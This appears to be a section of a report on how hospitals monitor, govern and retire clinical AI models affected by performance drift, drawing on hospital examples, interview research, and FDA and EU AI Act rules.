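*The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, collects examples from hospital executives. Most involve administrative or patient-facing software rather than clinical prediction models.

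| Tool | Main reason for dropping it | Evidence that drift was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| UW Health: emergency department volumes | Regular staffing made it unnecessary | None; it still performed appropriately |
| Baptist Health South Florida: virtual guide to the right kind of care | Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and it usually suggested overly urgent care | None reported |
| City of Hope: commercial documentation tool | Security and privacy concerns | None reported |
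| Mahaska Health: separate AI pilots | Unproven in clinical workflows, or likely to duplicate the record vendor's tools | None reported |

Low use of a tool is not automatically a reason to promote it. Baptist Health's guide directed people to urgent or emergency care nine times out of ten despite better alternatives, so wider use would have sent more patients to the wrong place.

All four cases point to a lack of value, a poor fit or legal risk rather than drift. They do not show that drift rarely ends a model's use, because UW Health does not count removal for errors or poor performance as retirement, and it has replaced some models with retrained or otherwise improved versions. A hospital that manages drift well may therefore replace models but retire few. A hospital that doesn't measure performance would not know if drift had made a tool useless.

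John Muir Health in California reported the opposite decision, keeping pilots despite poor adoption and disappointing results because the vendors were still improving the tools. This may be reasonable for a while, but without a deadline and a required level of benefit, a hospital could use the same reasoning to keep any tool.

### Who acts inside the hospital

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* draws on interviews with 21 experts, about half of them specialists in clinical informatics. The interviewees widely recognized that models deteriorate, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plans, even at large academic institutions that build AI. One interviewee recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed the data made no sense. Another, a chief medical informatics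 officer, said that nobody had monitored anything five years earlier, and that a yearly check had been the first step.

The study describes a responsibility vacuum, in which several professions help to deploy a model but none takes charge of its upkeep. The researchers especially blame incentives. Institutions are eager to launch new tools because they fear being "left behind", and a hospital that doesn't look for failures may escape liability for harm it never knew about. This explanation is plausible, but the interviews cannot establish how often it applies. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts, and all the participants did some academic research. Hospitals without academic staff may monitor their models even less.

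At Mayo Clinic, four members of the data science team took monthly turns checking the model, while its developer stayed free to retrain it. Whoever noticed a shift emailed the others so that they could decide together whether to act. This took little time for one model, but the work grows with the number of models. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reported that Duke Health had 52 algorithms under oversight in 2022. Checking that many models twice a week, at five to ten minutes per check, would take 9 to 17 hours a week, not counting time spent investigating alarms.

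Mayo's experience also shows the limits of such checks. Faust and colleagues describe the model as mostly stable over two years because its average prediction rose by only 0.005% a day. If they mean percentage points, the total rise is about 3.7 points, which could be large for a model whose predictions cluster near zero. If they mean a relative increase, the average rose by about 3.7%, which would hardly matter. Without outcome labels, the team could not tell whether patients' need for palliative care had risen too.

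Someone also needs the authority to act on the results of the checks. At Duke Health, each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who carry out the corrective steps after a safety event. UW Health has one committee for all its clinical AI, and each application has a subcommittee that continues to meet after launch. Joyce and colleagues recommend that, if possible, the team overseeing a tool exclude the people who deployed it, because they may be reluctant to admit that it has failed.

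Who can authorise a response should depend on what the response is. An engineer can repair a data feed and tell the model's owners afterwards. A designated clinician should be able to suspend alerts the same day, because waiting for a committee could expose more patients to harm. A committee has time to review the evidence before a model is recalibrated, retrained or retired. The staff who will answer the alerts need to agree to any new cut-off.

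### Regulated devices and locally built models

A hospital that buys a model usually cannot retrain it. If the software counts as a medical device, even changing the cut-off may be the manufacturer's decision. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that such a change can have a large effect on safety. They also report that emerging regulatory guidance gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring and managing drift. The hospital can collect evidence, report it and stop using the device.

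In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for future updates in advance. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing application for each one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance. The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a first final version in December 2024.

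Such a plan can shorten the time between detecting drift and correcting it, but only for changes the manufacturer anticipated. For example, a plan that covers recalibration with local data would not automatically allow the manufacturer to add vaccination status as a feature.

The FDA has been less definite about what should prompt a change. On September 30, 2025, almost ten months after it first finalized its advice on planning updates, it asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including what should trigger a reassessment. Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* notes that the request did not set new expectations.

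Public records give hospitals little help in judging how well manufacturers monitor their products. Dolin and colleagues cite a review of 692 devices that found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in the FDA's documents for 9% of them. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without describing such a study there, so 9% is not a direct estimate of how many do. But hospitals can rarely find a monitoring plan in those documents and usually have to ask the manufacturer for it.

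Evidence about failures is also limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. A low rate could mean that the devices are safe or that few people detect their errors. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of adverse events lacks the most important information about AI risks, such as whether a model's training data were representative. A hospital therefore cannot rely on the database to learn whether the same model has drifted at another hospital.

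The benefits are just as uncertain. By August 2026, researchers had tested only three of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices before authorization to see whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. A hospital considering withdrawal will rarely know how much benefit its patients would lose.

Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 26 requires the organization using it to monitor its operation. If that organization has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, so a hospital still has to decide how large a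 change gives it reason to think there is a risk.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The August 2027 end of the phase-in that Rotalinti and colleagues give is therefore out of date.

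A hospital that builds its own model has more freedom to change the features, the cut-off or the whole model, but it must do all the monitoring itself, and no manufacturer will warn it if something goes wrong. Joyce and colleagues ask US policymakers to clarify how the rules differ between homegrown and commercial tools. In the EU, Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts some devices that hospitals make for their own use from the usual conformity assessment. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* sets out a process for such devices that still includes real-world monitoring and eventual decommissioning.

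Hospitals should also monitor the models they cannot change. UW Health's committee does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify it and its performance is well known. This saves work, but the Scottish mammography system was also unchanged when scanner updates tripled its recall rate, an increase that only someone with local data could have seen.

The contract with the vendor determines how much a hospital can do about such a finding. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require vendors to announce any version change that could affect safety, and to agree on how to report problems. The hospital also needs a way to switch off the alerts without waiting for the vendor, and access to the stored predictions, which it needs to chart the alert rate and calculate PPV.
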